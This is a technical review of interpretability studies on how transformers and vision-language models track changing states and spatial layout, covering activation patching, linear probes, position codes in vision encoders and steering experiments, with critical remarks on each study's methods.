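Recurrent networks, which update one state after each token, learned in different stages. With five items, one such network first learned to tell apart classes of 24 arrangements. Each class corresponds to one location of a single item, so the network had in effect learned to follow one item before the rest. It later narrowed the classes to six arrangements, then two, and finally tracked all five items exactly.

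### Finding a location on a grid

Moving around a grid also changes a location step by step, but the order of the moves matters less. North then east leads to the same square as east then north. With $n_N$ for the number of moves north, and likewise for the other directions, the change in location is

$$(\Delta x, \Delta y) = (n_E - n_W,\; n_N - n_S).$$

Counts are therefore enough to compute a location, though not to compute the result of a series of swaps.

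Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained models with the GPT-2 small design on four-by-four grids. Each square had a random two-letter name that changed from one sequence to the next. A typical text was "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", which should continue with "aa". There were three training conditions:

- The foraging model read random walks of 120 steps and predicted the next move and square.
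- The Hamiltonian model read a walk that visited every square once, then wrote the shortest path between two squares.
- The mixed model started as the Hamiltonian model and received further training on shortest paths after random walks of 10 to 50 steps.

To find out when the foraging model stopped relying on the earlier direction words, the researchers zeroed the states of all but the last one at the input to one layer. On loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was near zero when they did this in early layers but 100% from layer 8 onwards. By then, the model had moved the necessary information to other tokens. For one step out and one step back, accuracy was already 100% from layer 2.

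Linear probes also read a square's coordinates best at layer 8, where they explained 93% of the variation, compared with 15% at layer 1. The directions for the two coordinates were almost perpendicular. Baumgartner and colleagues call this a cognitive map, the term for an animal's internal representation of space. However, they didn't patch the coordinates. The ablation shows that the model no longer needs the direction words, which would also be true if the last token already held the name of the next square.

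One experiment copied layer 1's output at the last direction word from a counterfactual run into an original run with a different square and direction. In 97.4% of trials, the model moved from the original square in the counterfactual direction. In 2.2%, it named the square from the counterfactual run. The copied vector therefore usually carried a direction to move in, while the original run supplied the location.

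Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that layer 1 performs the core spatial calculation, but this may be too strong. They describe the patch in one place as the output of the attention heads and in another as the token's whole hidden state. A whole hidden state that early in the network still contains the direction word, so copying it would be much like changing "SOUTH" to "NORTH" in the prompt.

The training task made a large difference. When the researchers repeated the ablation on the two shortest-path models, accuracy recovered only gradually with depth, and the models depended on the direction words through all 12 layers. The mixed model behaved this way too, despite its training on random walks. On five-by-five grids, the foraging model predicted a valid next step 98.3% of the time. The mixed model found the shortest path in 42.2% of cases. On paths between opposite edges, the mixed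 model succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the Hamiltonian model.

These scores don't isolate the effect of training, because the test tasks also differed. A next step often has several valid answers, while a shortest path requires a series of correct choices. The ablations also used loops for one model and shortest paths for the others. A planner may need the direction words for longer simply because it has to work out the connections among many squares, whereas closing a loop requires only one location.

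### What general pretrained models do

None of these experiments shows how a general language model follows changes described in ordinary text. Li and colleagues trained their models on about 900,000 sequences that included the correct arrangement after every step. Training like this shows what a transformer can learn, and sometimes what pretraining makes easier to learn, but not whether the model already had a permutation algorithm.

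Li and colleagues also tried English instructions such as "Swap positions 2 and 3" and again found associative patterns. But they trained the models on these instructions too. The wording may also have helped the models, because swaps are odd permutations and rotations are even ones, so a model could get the parity by counting the word "swap".

Evidence from models without such training suggests a different method. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* examined lists of boxes followed by instructions to add, remove or move objects. At the last token of CodeLlama-13B, probes could detect whether an object was in the queried box with almost 90% accuracy, but could place objects among all the boxes less than 30% of the time. If the model updated the boxes step by step, the queried box's earlier contents should have been readable in earlier layers, but they were not. The researchers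 conclude that the model gathers the relevant instructions in parallel once it reaches the question. They suspect that this shortcut depends on each instruction naming its objects, so it would not work for instructions such as "swap places 1 and 2".

The shortcut causes errors because an instruction to remove an object leaves a mark on the object's token that suppresses the object in every box, not only the one named. If the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, the hat should stay in Box 3. CodeLlama-13B left the object out of its answer in 84% of such cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. Erasing the mark restored the object to the answer in 66% and 59% of those failures, respectively.

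Swapping the contents of two boxes may also leave the original bindings in place. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) studied prompts in which Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and the boxes then exchange contents. The correct answer for Box R is "sock", the second object listed. In a counterfactual prompt that listed Box S first, the correct answer was the first object. Copying only the attention weights of one group of heads from the counterfactual run into the original run of Gemma 2 9B raised the logit of "rabbit", the first object in the original prompt, by 6.79. When the counterfactual changed the objects but not the boxes, the logit of the counterfactual answer rose by only 0.26. These heads therefore select a position in the original list, after taking the swap into account.

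The model can handle a single swap without combining steps, though, by finding the other box named in the instruction. Oh and Demberg also added a swap between two irrelevant boxes, but the same shortcut still works there.

Some evidence suggests that a pretrained model updates its state before it reads the question. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave Gemma 4 26B histories with two swaps. They replaced the hidden states at the last swap in the original run with those from a counterfactual history. This moved the reported locations towards the counterfactual ones in 28 to 59% of questions, depending on the condition, compared with 13 to 39% for a sham edit. The ranges overlap, so the effect is modest, and the model's tracking broke down from three swaps onwards.

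That limit applies when the model answers immediately. With reasoning turned on, Gemma reread the written history and undid the patch's effect in 38 of 39 cases. The 13 models that Dai and Fan tested both ways could track a median of 4.6 times as many swaps with reasoning as without it. A model that writes out each arrangement can read the latest one from its own text instead of combining all the swaps in a single pass.

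## The layout of objects in an image

A model told to swap two boxes has to work out the new arrangement, whereas an image shows the arrangement directly. A language model can't take pixels as input, so a vision-language model also has a vision encoder, which turns the image into vectors called visual tokens. The language model then processes these tokens together with the words of the question.

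### From pixels to visual tokens

The encoders in this research are also transformers. An encoder cuts the image into small square patches, gives each patch a vector, and uses attention to mix information between patches. It usually has no causal mask, so a patch can take in information from patches on every side.

An image encoder needs a position code for the same reason a language model does. Gemma 3's encoder adds a learned position vector to each patch at the input. Qwen2-VL's encoder uses a two-dimensional form of RoPE, in which attention depends on how many rows and columns separate two patches.

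A small network called a projector then converts the encoder's output into vectors of the size the language model uses. In Cui and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2-VL-7B, each visual token covers 28 by 28 pixels and each image becomes a grid of 12 by 12 tokens. The language model receives this grid as a sequence, row by row, so a token and the one directly below it are 12 places apart.

### A place first, then a colour

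Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that Qwen2-VL-7B first identifies an object's position and then retrieves what is there. They showed the model images of several coloured shapes with a caption that described all but one, which the model then had to describe. With six objects, PCA separated the last token's states most clearly by the remaining object's position in layers 19 and 20, and by its colour and shape in layers 23 to 27.

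To test whether the model uses an object's place, they patched the outputs of attention heads at the last token. Suppose the original image has a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the caption reads "This is an image with a red square and a". The counterfactual image swaps the two objects but has the same caption, so the next word should be "blue" in both runs. If a head carries the place of the object missing from the caption, its output in the counterfactual run should indicate the left side. Copying that output into the original run should then make "red" more likely, because the red square is on the left in the original image. The heads with this effect were mainly in layers 18 to 21.

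Assouel and colleagues call this information a position ID. It is a kind of location ID, a signal that marks an object's place in a scene whatever the object is. In a second test, a new object replaced the blue circle in the counterfactual image. The heads that carried the new object's colour were mainly in layers 21 to 27.

This second group of heads has to find the right part of the image, and Assouel and colleagues proposed that it does so by matching position IDs. They measured the average difference between the attention keys at two places, A and B, over many images:

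$$D_{A\to B} = \mathbb{E}\big[k_B - k_A\big].$$

They then added this difference to the keys of the object at A and subtracted it from the keys of the object at B, much as Feng and Steinhardt had shifted the tags of people and countries. When asked for the colour of the shape at A, the model gave the colour of the shape at B in 93 to 99% of cases, depending on the two places. The shift worked from layer 21 on, but far less well in earlier layers.

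Models often confuse objects that share colours and shapes, and position IDs were weaker in such images. With 16 objects, the model described the missing one correctly 79% of the time when the objects were varied and 59% when they were similar. The researchers then replaced the last token's state at layer 18 with the average state for the same place in the varied images. Accuracy on the similar objects rose to 70%, so a poor location signal seems to cause about half the difference.

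### Three squares in a row

Either the encoder supplies the last token's location signal or the language model works it out from the visual tokens. Cui and colleagues tried to determine which, mainly using images of three coloured squares in a row or a column. They always used the middle square as the reference point in the question, as in "The color of the square to the left of the green square is".

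Their last-token patches on Qwen2-VL-7B, described earlier, transferred a place in layers 20 to 22 and the colour itself in later layers. All five models in the study, from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families, showed these stages, but at different depths. In Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, the patches transferred a place in layers 22 to 25 of 36.

The counterfactual question was about a different direction from the original question. The copied vector could therefore have encoded either "the third square" or "the one on the right", which both lead to the same colour.

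### Order in the background

Cui and colleagues trained linear probes on the visual tokens from the projector to test whether the tokens encode order before the language model processes them. They trained one probe on 90 images to label the tokens of the three squares as first, second or third, and it was nearly perfect on 30 new images.

They then applied the probes to the rest of the image. When the squares were in a row, a probe gave most of the blank background above and below each square the same label as that square, such as "first" for the left one, so the labels divided the image into vertical strips. Squares in a column produced horizontal strips, and squares on a diagonal produced diagonal bands. This differs from text, where ordering IDs are usually found on one token or a few neighbouring ones.

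However, a strip may reflect only a token's column. The left square was always in the same columns, so a probe could succeed by reading the column, which it can also do on background tokens. In Gemma 3 4B, this is almost certainly how the strips begin. At layer 0 of the encoder, the probe already gave the right label an average probability of 0.90 on background tokens in the same strip, compared with 0.20 elsewhere. No attention has taken place at that point, so a background token can't contain information about the squares. In Qwen2-VL-7B, whose encoder adds no position vector at the input, the probe was at chance at layer 0 and the strips formed over the first five to ten layers.

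Another test separated column from order. Cui and colleagues shifted all three squares left in some images and right in others, so that one spot held the third square in the left layout and the first square in the right layout. A probe that reads only columns would get this spot wrong half the time. Because the spot accounts for two of the six cases (three squares in each of two layouts), such a probe could score at most 5/6, or 83%. Gemma's probe scored 81% at layer 0, which column information alone could explain. By layer 10, the probes scored more than 99% in both models, so the encoders had added information about where the other squares were.

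Information about columns also remained. A probe trained on one layout and tested on the other scored at most 10% in Gemma and 60% in Qwen.

### Swapping squares and swapping strips

To test whether the language model uses this information, Cui and colleagues copied parts of one image onto another. Suppose the original image shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, and the counterfactual image shows blue, green and red. The researchers copied the counterfactual's right strip onto the original's left strip, since both contain a red square. They also copied the counterfactual's left strip onto the original's right strip, since both contain a blue square. The colours stayed where they were in the sequence, but the tokens in the two outer strips now came from the opposite side of the counterfactual image.

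Swapping the visual tokens of the squares together with their background changed the answer from "red" to "blue" when the question asked for the square to the left of the green one. The swap worked on the visual tokens themselves and on their states in the language model up to about layer 24. Swapping only the squares' tokens, without the background, did not reliably change the answer at any layer. The result was the same with 15 photographic backgrounds in place of the blank one.

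The background therefore matters, but the comparison is uneven. Patching the two squares replaces eight of the 144 tokens (four per square), while patching the two strips replaces 96 (48 per strip), two thirds of the image. Swapping the background but not the squares would show how much effect the background has by itself.

The failure of the smaller patch is also hard to reconcile with Assouel and colleagues' key shift, which changed the answer in the same model by editing only the objects' own tokens. The key shift may have given a stronger signal than the tokens of a single image do, because it used an average difference between two places and applied it in all the late layers. Its question also named a shape rather than a direction, which may matter. But if location information on the objects' tokens is enough to redirect the heads that fetch a colour, swapping the tokens' whole states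 just before those heads should have redirected them too.

This disagreement remains open. The conference version of *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) places position IDs in the objects' own patches, according to *Reproduction of "Visual symbolic mechanisms"*, a blog post that repeats many of the experiments. The reproduction confirmed that place comes before features, but could not get similar results for position IDs in the objects' patches. This failure is only weak evidence against the claim, because the attention heads were mostly chosen from one sample per condition and the prompt had to be changed.

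### A back-up in the language model

Cui and colleagues next removed the encoder's information about order. They replaced each square's tokens with those of a square of the same colour that stood alone in the middle of an image, so the tokens of all three squares now carried the same location. They also replaced the background with that of an empty image. The table shows accuracy before and after these replacements.

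| Model | Squares | Shapes | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 100% → 60% | 100% → 62% | 100% → 43% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100% → 62% | 100% → 51% | 96% → 19% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98% → 57% | 99% → 64% | 99% → 54% |
| Pixtral 12B | 55% → 41% | 55% → 78% | 63% → 42% |

The large drops in Qwen and Gemma show how much these models depend on the encoder. Cui and colleagues also note that accuracy mostly stayed above chance, which they put at 33% because there are three items. But the question names the middle item, so a model that picked one of the other two at random would score 50%. Most scores for squares and shapes are only slightly above 50%, and three of the four for everyday objects are below it.

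Patching gives better evidence that the language model can make up for some of the loss. With the encoder's order removed, swapping only the squares' tokens now changed Qwen2-VL-7B's answer, but only in layers 11 to 20. Those tokens carried no order information in the earlier layers, but the language model had apparently added it by the middle layers. Cui and colleagues could use only prompts that the model still answered correctly, which left few for some directions, but lucky guesses wouldn't explain why the patch worked only in those layers.

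It is less clear where the language model gets this order. It could use the sequence of the visual tokens or its own position encoding, but it could also copy each square's location from the background next to it. The encoder gives every patch a position code, even in an empty image, so the new background may still have contained information about columns and rows. The experiment therefore shows that the language model can attach order to objects, but not that it can do so without position information from the encoder.

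When the researchers patched the encoder's tokens with the shifted layouts, some of the model's probability went to the answer that order predicts and some to the answer that absolute location predicts. Patching the language model's own signal produced almost only the answer that order predicts.

Pixtral seems to always depend on the back-up. Even with the encoder's output intact, swapping strips changed its answer only in layers 8 to 17, the same layers in which swapping objects worked after the removal. This may also explain why Pixtral was much worse at the task to begin with.

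### Strengthening order in photographs

If the encoder's order signal guides the answer, strengthening it might correct mistakes. Cui and colleagues tested this on photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, with questions such as whether a dog is to the left or right of a newspaper. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the two options, and counted it as correct only if both answers were right, so guessing would score 25%.

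The edit added the probes' directions to every visual token $t$:

$$emb_t \leftarrow emb_t + \alpha_i \cdot probe_i .$$

Here $probe_i$ is the direction for one label, such as "left", and $\alpha_i$ sets the strength, from 1 to 15. The edit needs no information about where the objects are. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly.

| Edit | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
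| None | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Random directions, best strength for each question | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Order directions, best strength for each question | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Order directions, one strength for all | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Order directions, strength 6, all questions retested | 0.54 | 0.71 |

The gains to 0.72 and 0.82 are upper limits. For each question a model got wrong, the researchers tried every strength of the edit and counted a success if any of them worked. They also assumed that the edit would not make any correct answer wrong. Random directions were scored the same way, so the gap between the two kinds of direction is more informative than the gain itself.

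When the researchers retested every question, most of Gemma's gain disappeared. The edit corrected 23% of its mistakes but made 19% of its correct answers wrong. Qwen kept more of its gain, with 37% of its mistakes corrected and 6% of its correct answers made wrong. Asking Qwen to reason step by step raised its accuracy further, to 0.75, but made 18% of its correct answers wrong.

Cui and colleagues also chose the strength on about 70% of the mistakes and tested it on the rest. Across both axes, the order directions corrected a total of 18 of 52 held-out mistakes in Qwen and 15 of 62 in Gemma, compared with 9 and 7 for random directions. The advantage was larger on What'sUp, a set of photographs of one object placed beside another. The order directions corrected 15 of 33 held-out mistakes in Qwen and 78 of 134 in Gemma, compared with 0 and 17 for random directions.

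These directions do more than random ones, but it isn't clear why. The formula adds the same vector to every token, so the difference between a token on the left and one on the right stays the same. The edit may make later layers more sensitive to that difference, or it may help in some less specific way. In Qwen, a probe trained on left and right corrected 33% of mistakes about above and below, almost as many as a probe trained on above and below (35%). Cui and colleagues take this as a sign of a shared code for order, but a less specific benefit could also explain the result.

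Larger models leave little to correct. Qwen2-VL-7B already answered 96% of the COCO questions correctly, and Qwen3-VL-8B answered 99%.

### Location IDs on the words of the question

To answer a question about the three squares, a model has to retrieve a colour from the image, but to say whether a dog is to the left or right of a cat, it has to give the relation between two objects named in the question. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the second kind of question in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* and found location information in the model's activations at the words for the objects.

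Researchers ran a model on a photograph and on its mirror image, asking the same question each time. In each test, they copied the states at one layer from the mirrored run into the original run, for all the visual tokens, all the text tokens, or only the words that name the objects. Patching the visual tokens had a strong effect in early layers and a weaker one with depth, while the effect of patching the text tokens grew in later layers. Patching the object words had an effect only in a narrow band of middle layers, by which point information about the objects' locations had moved from the visual tokens to the words of the question.

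Kang and colleagues then isolated the location information, which they call a spatial ID. They placed objects in each cell of a four-by-four grid and saved the state of the object's word. With $h_o(i,j)$ for the state when object $o$ is in cell $(i,j)$ and $\bar h_o$ for the average over all 16 cells, the ID for a cell is

$$\Delta(i,j) = \mathbb{E}_o\big[h_o(i,j) - \bar h_o\big].$$

Subtracting $\bar h_o$ removes what is specific to the object. In the middle layers, the 16 IDs roughly formed a grid that matched the cells. A rank-three linear map from position codes to IDs explained most of their variation ($R^2$ of about 0.85 or more), which suggests the IDs come largely from those codes. The researchers found similar IDs for time in video models.

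To test whether models use the IDs, the researchers added one to the state of an object's word and subtracted the ID for the mirrored cell. Across 11 models, this reversed a median of just under 65% of left-right answers on COCO photographs, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. Each ID was five times as long as the word's own state, which may be why even random vectors reversed so many answers.

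The IDs are concentrated on the object words but also appear on other words. In a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, applying the edit to the object words reversed 81% of answers, while applying it to "left" and "right" in the question reversed 48%.

These results are consistent with Cui and colleagues' claim that the encoder is the main source of order, because the IDs belong to a later stage. The encoder adds locations to the visual tokens, the locations are transferred to the words for the objects in the middle layers, and the last token uses them to produce the answer. The studies do seem to differ on how long the visual tokens matter. Swapping strips worked up to about layer 24 of 28, whereas Kang and colleagues' image patches stopped working after the middle layers. The difference in the questions put to the models can explain this. Once "dog" and "cat" carry their locations, the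 model can choose between "left" and "right" without the image, but it still needs the image in the late layers to name the colour of an unnamed square.

### Mirroring only the position code

A visual token contains both the content of its image patch and its location, so patching the token changes both unless the images match as closely as the coloured squares do. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, a separate group, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), changed only the position code.

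The researchers left every pixel in place but reversed the order of the column position codes inside the encoder. In an image $W$ patches wide, column $w$ got the code of column $W-1-w$. This amounts to an activation patch that copies only the position codes from a run on the flipped image. In a second condition, they mirrored the column positions that the language model assigns to the visual tokens. The test used 383 left-right questions from the CV-Bench benchmark.

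| Result | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as for the flipped image, without an edit | 8.6% | 6.3% | 19.8% |
| Same answer as for the flipped image, encoder's code mirrored | 93.2% | 89.6% | 84.3% |
| Answers changed by mirroring the encoder's code | 95.4% | 93.9% | 88.5% |
| Answers changed by mirroring the language model's positions | 0.3% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

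The last two rows include only questions that the model answered correctly for both the original and the flipped image. Mirroring the encoder's code usually produced the answer for the flipped image, while mirroring the language model's positions had almost no effect.

The second test is weak in Qwen2.5-VL because the edit rotates the language model's queries and keys by at most 0.0062 radians. In InternVL3 it rotates them by 0.32 radians on average, but few answers changed. Reversing the order in which each row's visual tokens reach the language model also changed few answers, at most 3% in any of these models.

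The high figures in the table overstate how precisely the answer follows the code. These questions have only two options, so any edit that disrupts the model will often produce the opposite answer. Cui, Yang and colleagues therefore also shuffled the columns at random. In the three models above and a smaller Qwen2.5-VL, shuffles that reversed the order of the two objects changed the answer 19 to 31 percentage points more often than shuffles that kept it. But even the shuffles that kept the order changed 17 to 44% of answers. The models' answers do tend to follow the order of the objects in the code, but part of the effect comes from the edit disrupting the model.

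Questions with four options give clearer evidence. In What'sUp, an object can be to the left of, to the right of, on or under another. Mirroring the code switched 72 to 95% of the left-right answers to the opposite side. In the Qwen models, most of the answers that changed under random shuffles changed to something other than the opposite side.

The effect is also concentrated in a few layers of the encoder. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 28 of the 32 encoder layers restrict attention to small windows, and the other four let every patch attend to the whole image. Mirroring the code in those four layers changed 95.4% of answers, as many as mirroring it in all 32, while mirroring it in the other 28 changed only 6.7%. Comparing two distant objects seems to require the layers with whole-image attention.

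Both groups trace order mainly to the encoder, but they differ on how well the language model can work out order without the encoder's help. When Cui, Yang and colleagues removed the encoder's column code, left-right accuracy fell to between 48% and 50% in the three models they tested, which is what guessing would give. The language model's back-up looks stronger in the three-squares study, where Qwen and Gemma scored up to 64%. The difference between the studies is smaller if guessing in the three-squares study gives 50% instead of 33%. The position-code study also found a slight back-up. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-2B still answered a few questions consistently (47 and 44), and about 30% of those answers changed when the researchers mirrored both the order and the positions of the tokens in the language model.

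Mistakes also have causes other than a weak location signal. Cui, Yang and colleagues swapped the two objects in each question, so that "Is the cup left or right of the plate?" became "Is the plate left or right of the cup?" The swap should reverse a correct answer, but in Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3-2B, 64 to 93% of the wrong answers stayed the same. The model may have failed to locate the objects, ignored one of them, or failed to attach the relation to the right one. A clearer location signal would help with the first of these failures but not necessarily with the other two.

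## Left and right in pictures and in text

To answer "Is the red circle to the left or right of the blue square?", a model needs the locations of both objects and must identify which one the question is about. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (Song, Paperno and Gatt, 2026) calls the red circle the target and the blue square the reference. The correct answer reverses if only the objects' positions in the scene are swapped (a location swap), or if only the question changes, to ask where the blue square is relative to the red circle (a role reversal).

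Song and colleagues gave each scene to a vision-language model both as an image and as a written description with a blank white image. They also gave the description to the underlying text-only language model. The synthetic scenes had two or three coloured shapes in a row or column. Some descriptions listed the shapes from left to right and others from right to left, so the first object mentioned wasn't always on the left.

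All ten vision-language models in the study did better with images than with text. Five made no mistakes on the synthetic images, even in the paired tests, where a model must answer both the original question and its swapped or reversed version correctly. Ordinary accuracy was sometimes misleading. The text-only Vicuna models that several versions of LLaVA are built on scored 50% on the synthetic descriptions by almost always answering "left" or "above", and scored 0% in both paired tests. On the What'sUp photographs, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B was 89% accurate but got both answers right in only 81% of role reversals and 78% of location swaps.

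### From the scene to the question to the answer

The researchers then patched LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, InternVL3.5-8B, Pixtral 12B and their text-only base models. They restored states from the original run into the counterfactual run, in which either the objects' places or their roles had changed, and measured

$$M = \text{logit}(\text{original answer}) - \text{logit}(\text{counterfactual answer}).$$

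Before patching, $M$ is negative in the counterfactual run, because the experiment includes only pairs in which the model preferred the correct answer in both runs. The recovery rate is the share of pairs in which the patch makes $M$ positive. Unlike normalised recovery, it does not count partial improvements, so a patch that raises $M$ from −3 to −0.1 is a failure.

After a location swap, patching was most effective on the scene tokens in early to middle layers, on the words for the two objects in the question in middle layers, and on the last token in late layers. After a role reversal, patching the scene had no effect because the scene comes before the question, so the causal mask makes its states identical in both runs. Patching the object words in the question restored the answer, as did patching the last token in later layers.

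With images, patching all the visual tokens restored nearly every answer. This has to happen in the first layer, where the patch gives the language model the original image, so the informative result is the depth at which the effect moves away from the visual tokens. Patching only the objects' visual tokens worked less well than patching the whole rows or columns containing them, which fits the earlier finding about background strips.

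With text, the most effective scene tokens to patch were the objects' names in the description. Their recovery rate peaked at about 0.95 in the vision-language models and 0.73 in the text-only ones. But swapping two objects in a left-to-right list also changes which one comes first. The activations at the names could therefore have encoded each object's place in the list, which the model then combined with the list's stated direction.

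The position where patching is effective also shifts towards the last token in tasks that aren't spatial. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes this shift in text-only models that had to complete "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the". Patching was effective at the subject's token in early layers and at the last token in late ones. For spatial questions, the effective position moves to the object words in the question before it reaches the last token.

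Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether information from the image reaches the answer through the question's tokens. They ran Qwen3-VL-4B on one image, but replaced the states of the question's tokens in every layer with states from a run on another image. They did not patch the last token. When the question was about the relation between two objects, the answer followed the patched tokens in 98% of synthetic cases and 91% of natural ones. When the model had to name an object, the answer followed them in 0% of synthetic cases and 3% of natural ones, so that information apparently reached the last token directly from the image.

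Blocking an attention route shows whether the model can manage without it, but not whether the model normally uses it. When Salazar and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the image, the model named objects as accurately as before, although patching had shown that it normally uses this route. The model could fall back on information in the question's tokens. When the researchers replaced the image with random noise and patched in the question tokens' states from a run on the real image, the model still named all the synthetic objects and 82% of the natural ones.

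### Locations on the object words

To find out what the object words carry, Song and colleagues computed location IDs much as Kang and colleagues had computed spatial IDs. They subtracted the average state for each kind of object, then averaged what was left at each location. They did this separately for the objects in the scene and for the words in the question. The difference between the IDs for right and left gives an axis. Subtracting the reference's state from the target's and projecting the result onto this axis gives a score. The sign of the score should indicate which object is further right. It was usually correct on new scenes, with text as well as images, while perpendicular axes did little better than chance.

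The next test reversed the direction, patching from the counterfactual scene into the original run. In all three models, this shifted the score at the question's object words towards the counterfactual layout. The table shows how often the answer also changed, averaged over all layers.

| Input | States replaced | LLaVA-1.6 | InternVL3.5 | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | All visual tokens | 62.9% | 69.1% | 51.2% |
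| Image | Objects and their rows or columns | 34.0% | 11.6% | 5.1% |
| Text, vision-language model | Object names in the description | 17.7% | 24.3% | 13.7% |
| Text, text-only base | Object names in the description | 20.0% | 15.6% | 10.3% |

These averages are much lower than the peaks of 0.95 and 0.73 and aren't comparable to them, because they include late layers. By those layers, the information has already left the scene tokens, so patching those tokens has no effect.

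Directly editing the activations for the question's words had a larger effect. If the red circle is on the left and the blue square is on the right, the edit subtracts the ID for left from "red circle" and adds the ID for right, then does the reverse for "blue square". This gives each object's words the other object's location. At the best layer, the edit reversed the preferred answer in 75% to 94% of cases with images across models. With text, it did so in 54% to 87% of cases in the vision-language models and 46% to 65% in the text-only models they were built from. Random directions of the same length, perpendicular directions and IDs with shuffled labels all had much weaker effects. A model can therefore use location information on object words without any training on images, though the edit worked best after such training.

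### Which object the question is about

The same two locations give opposite answers when the target and reference change roles, so the model must also represent the roles somewhere. Song and colleagues looked for them by comparing an object's state when it was the target with its state when it was the reference:

$$d_{role} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t}\big(h^{target}_{o,t} - h^{reference}_{o,t}\big)\Big].$$

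The sum covers two wordings $t$: "Is the blue square to the left or right of the green triangle?" and "Relative to the green triangle, is the blue square on the left or right?" The target comes first in one and second in the other, so order of mention should largely cancel out. The differences for individual objects pointed in similar directions, which suggests a common code for role across objects.

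Subtracting this direction from the target and adding it to the reference makes their roles less distinct. This edit reduced the model's preference for the correct answer more than edits along random perpendicular directions did, mainly in early to middle layers. Stronger edits reduced the preference further.

The opposite edit, which makes the roles more distinct, improved the models' consistency on photographs. Song and colleagues chose the edit's strength on synthetic scenes and kept it fixed. On part of What'sUp, the share of role-reversal pairs with both answers correct rose in all nine combinations of model and input. The gains were 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points with images and up to 8.8 points with text. The largest was for Pixtral's text-only base, which rose from 50.0% to 58.8%. On left-right questions from another benchmark, GQA, InternVL's base improved from 48.3% to 66.1%.

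A weak role signal could explain the errors that Cui, Yang and colleagues found, in which a model gives the same wrong answer whichever object the question asks about. The small gains with images suggest that the weak signal explains only some of these errors, or that this edit strengthens the signal imperfectly. Consistency after location swaps also mostly improved, so the edit may help with more than roles.

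### Spatial layout in text-only models

Other studies have looked for spatial layout in language models that never receive images. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Linear probes at the end of the sentence identified the relation almost perfectly. This is weak evidence of a spatial layout, because a probe could succeed by detecting the word "above".

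The researchers also examined how the relations were arranged. In a spatial code, "left" and "right" should point in opposite directions, and "above" plus "left" should give the direction for "above and left". Both predictions held well after PCA had reduced the states to three dimensions. In layer 24, the cosine between a sum of two directions and the matching diagonal averaged 0.99 in the reduced space but only 0.40 in the full space. "In front" and "behind" were almost perfect opposites in the reduced space (0.995, where 1 means exactly opposite) but showed little opposition in the full one (0.11). The states evidently contain an orderly spatial part, along with much else that differs between relations.

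To test whether the model uses these directions, Tehenan and colleagues added one to the last token's state and asked where the object was. The model gave the relation they had added in 74.3% of cases overall:

| Direction added | Success |
|---|---|
| Above | 100% |
| Below | 100% |
| Left | 100% |
| Right | 79% |
| In front | 62% |
| Behind | 5% |

Steering did worst on "behind", although the probes had no general difficulty decoding the relations, which shows how much harder a relation can be to control than to decode. The researchers suggest that phrases of several words, such as "in front of", are harder to steer, but that can't explain the result for "behind", which is a single word. The successful edits are also ambiguous, because an edit to the last token before the answer could make the word "left" more likely without moving the object in any internal layout. Song and colleagues'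 edits are less ambiguous because they act on the object words and affect the answer only through later layers.

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used tasks in which the text doesn't state the answer. One gave a chain of relations, such as "A is left of B, B is above C", and asked about the two ends. Another listed turns and asked for the final direction. A third listed movements and other operations on a point and asked for its final coordinates.

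For the English versions, linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct explained at most 37% of the variation in relative position and 40% in coordinates. Both peaks came in layers 19 and 20 of 28, and the information was much harder to read in the final layers. The probes found essentially no information about direction after turns. The model correctly answered 49% of the relation questions, 62% of the coordinate questions and 28% of the direction questions, where its score was close to guessing.

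An and colleagues report activation patching only for the coordinate task. Patching in states from a counterfactual run shifted the model's answer towards the counterfactual coordinates, and the effect was strongest in layers 14 to 18 and minimal in the final layers. They also removed the internal features that seemed most spatial, which reduced accuracy by 14.5% on the coordinate task and 29% on the direction task. Removing other features made almost no difference. The 29% drop is hard to interpret because the model was barely better than guessing on directions before the removal, and the probes had found no direction information.

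In *Autoregressive Mosaics*, Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2026) asked eight text-and-code-only models to write programs that draw pictures. When the prompt gave the exact position and size of every shape, all eight models reproduced them almost perfectly. When it only named the subject, the models' average scores for picture quality ranged from 1.75 to 3.57 out of 5, as rated by one of two vision-language models used as judges. Probes found a coarse layout before the program began, but only as much of it as the prompt implied. Nedungadi and colleagues conclude that the models keep track of the picture as they write instead of carrying out a finished plan, much as a model following moves on a grid must update its location.

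### When an encoded location doesn't change the answer

In An and colleagues' study, probes recovered relative position from Llama-3-8B-Instruct about as well as from Qwen, but Llama answered only 4% of the English relation questions correctly. It seems to be an extreme case of a model not using the spatial information it contains, although 4% is so far below chance on a multiple-choice test that the model may have failed to answer in the required format.

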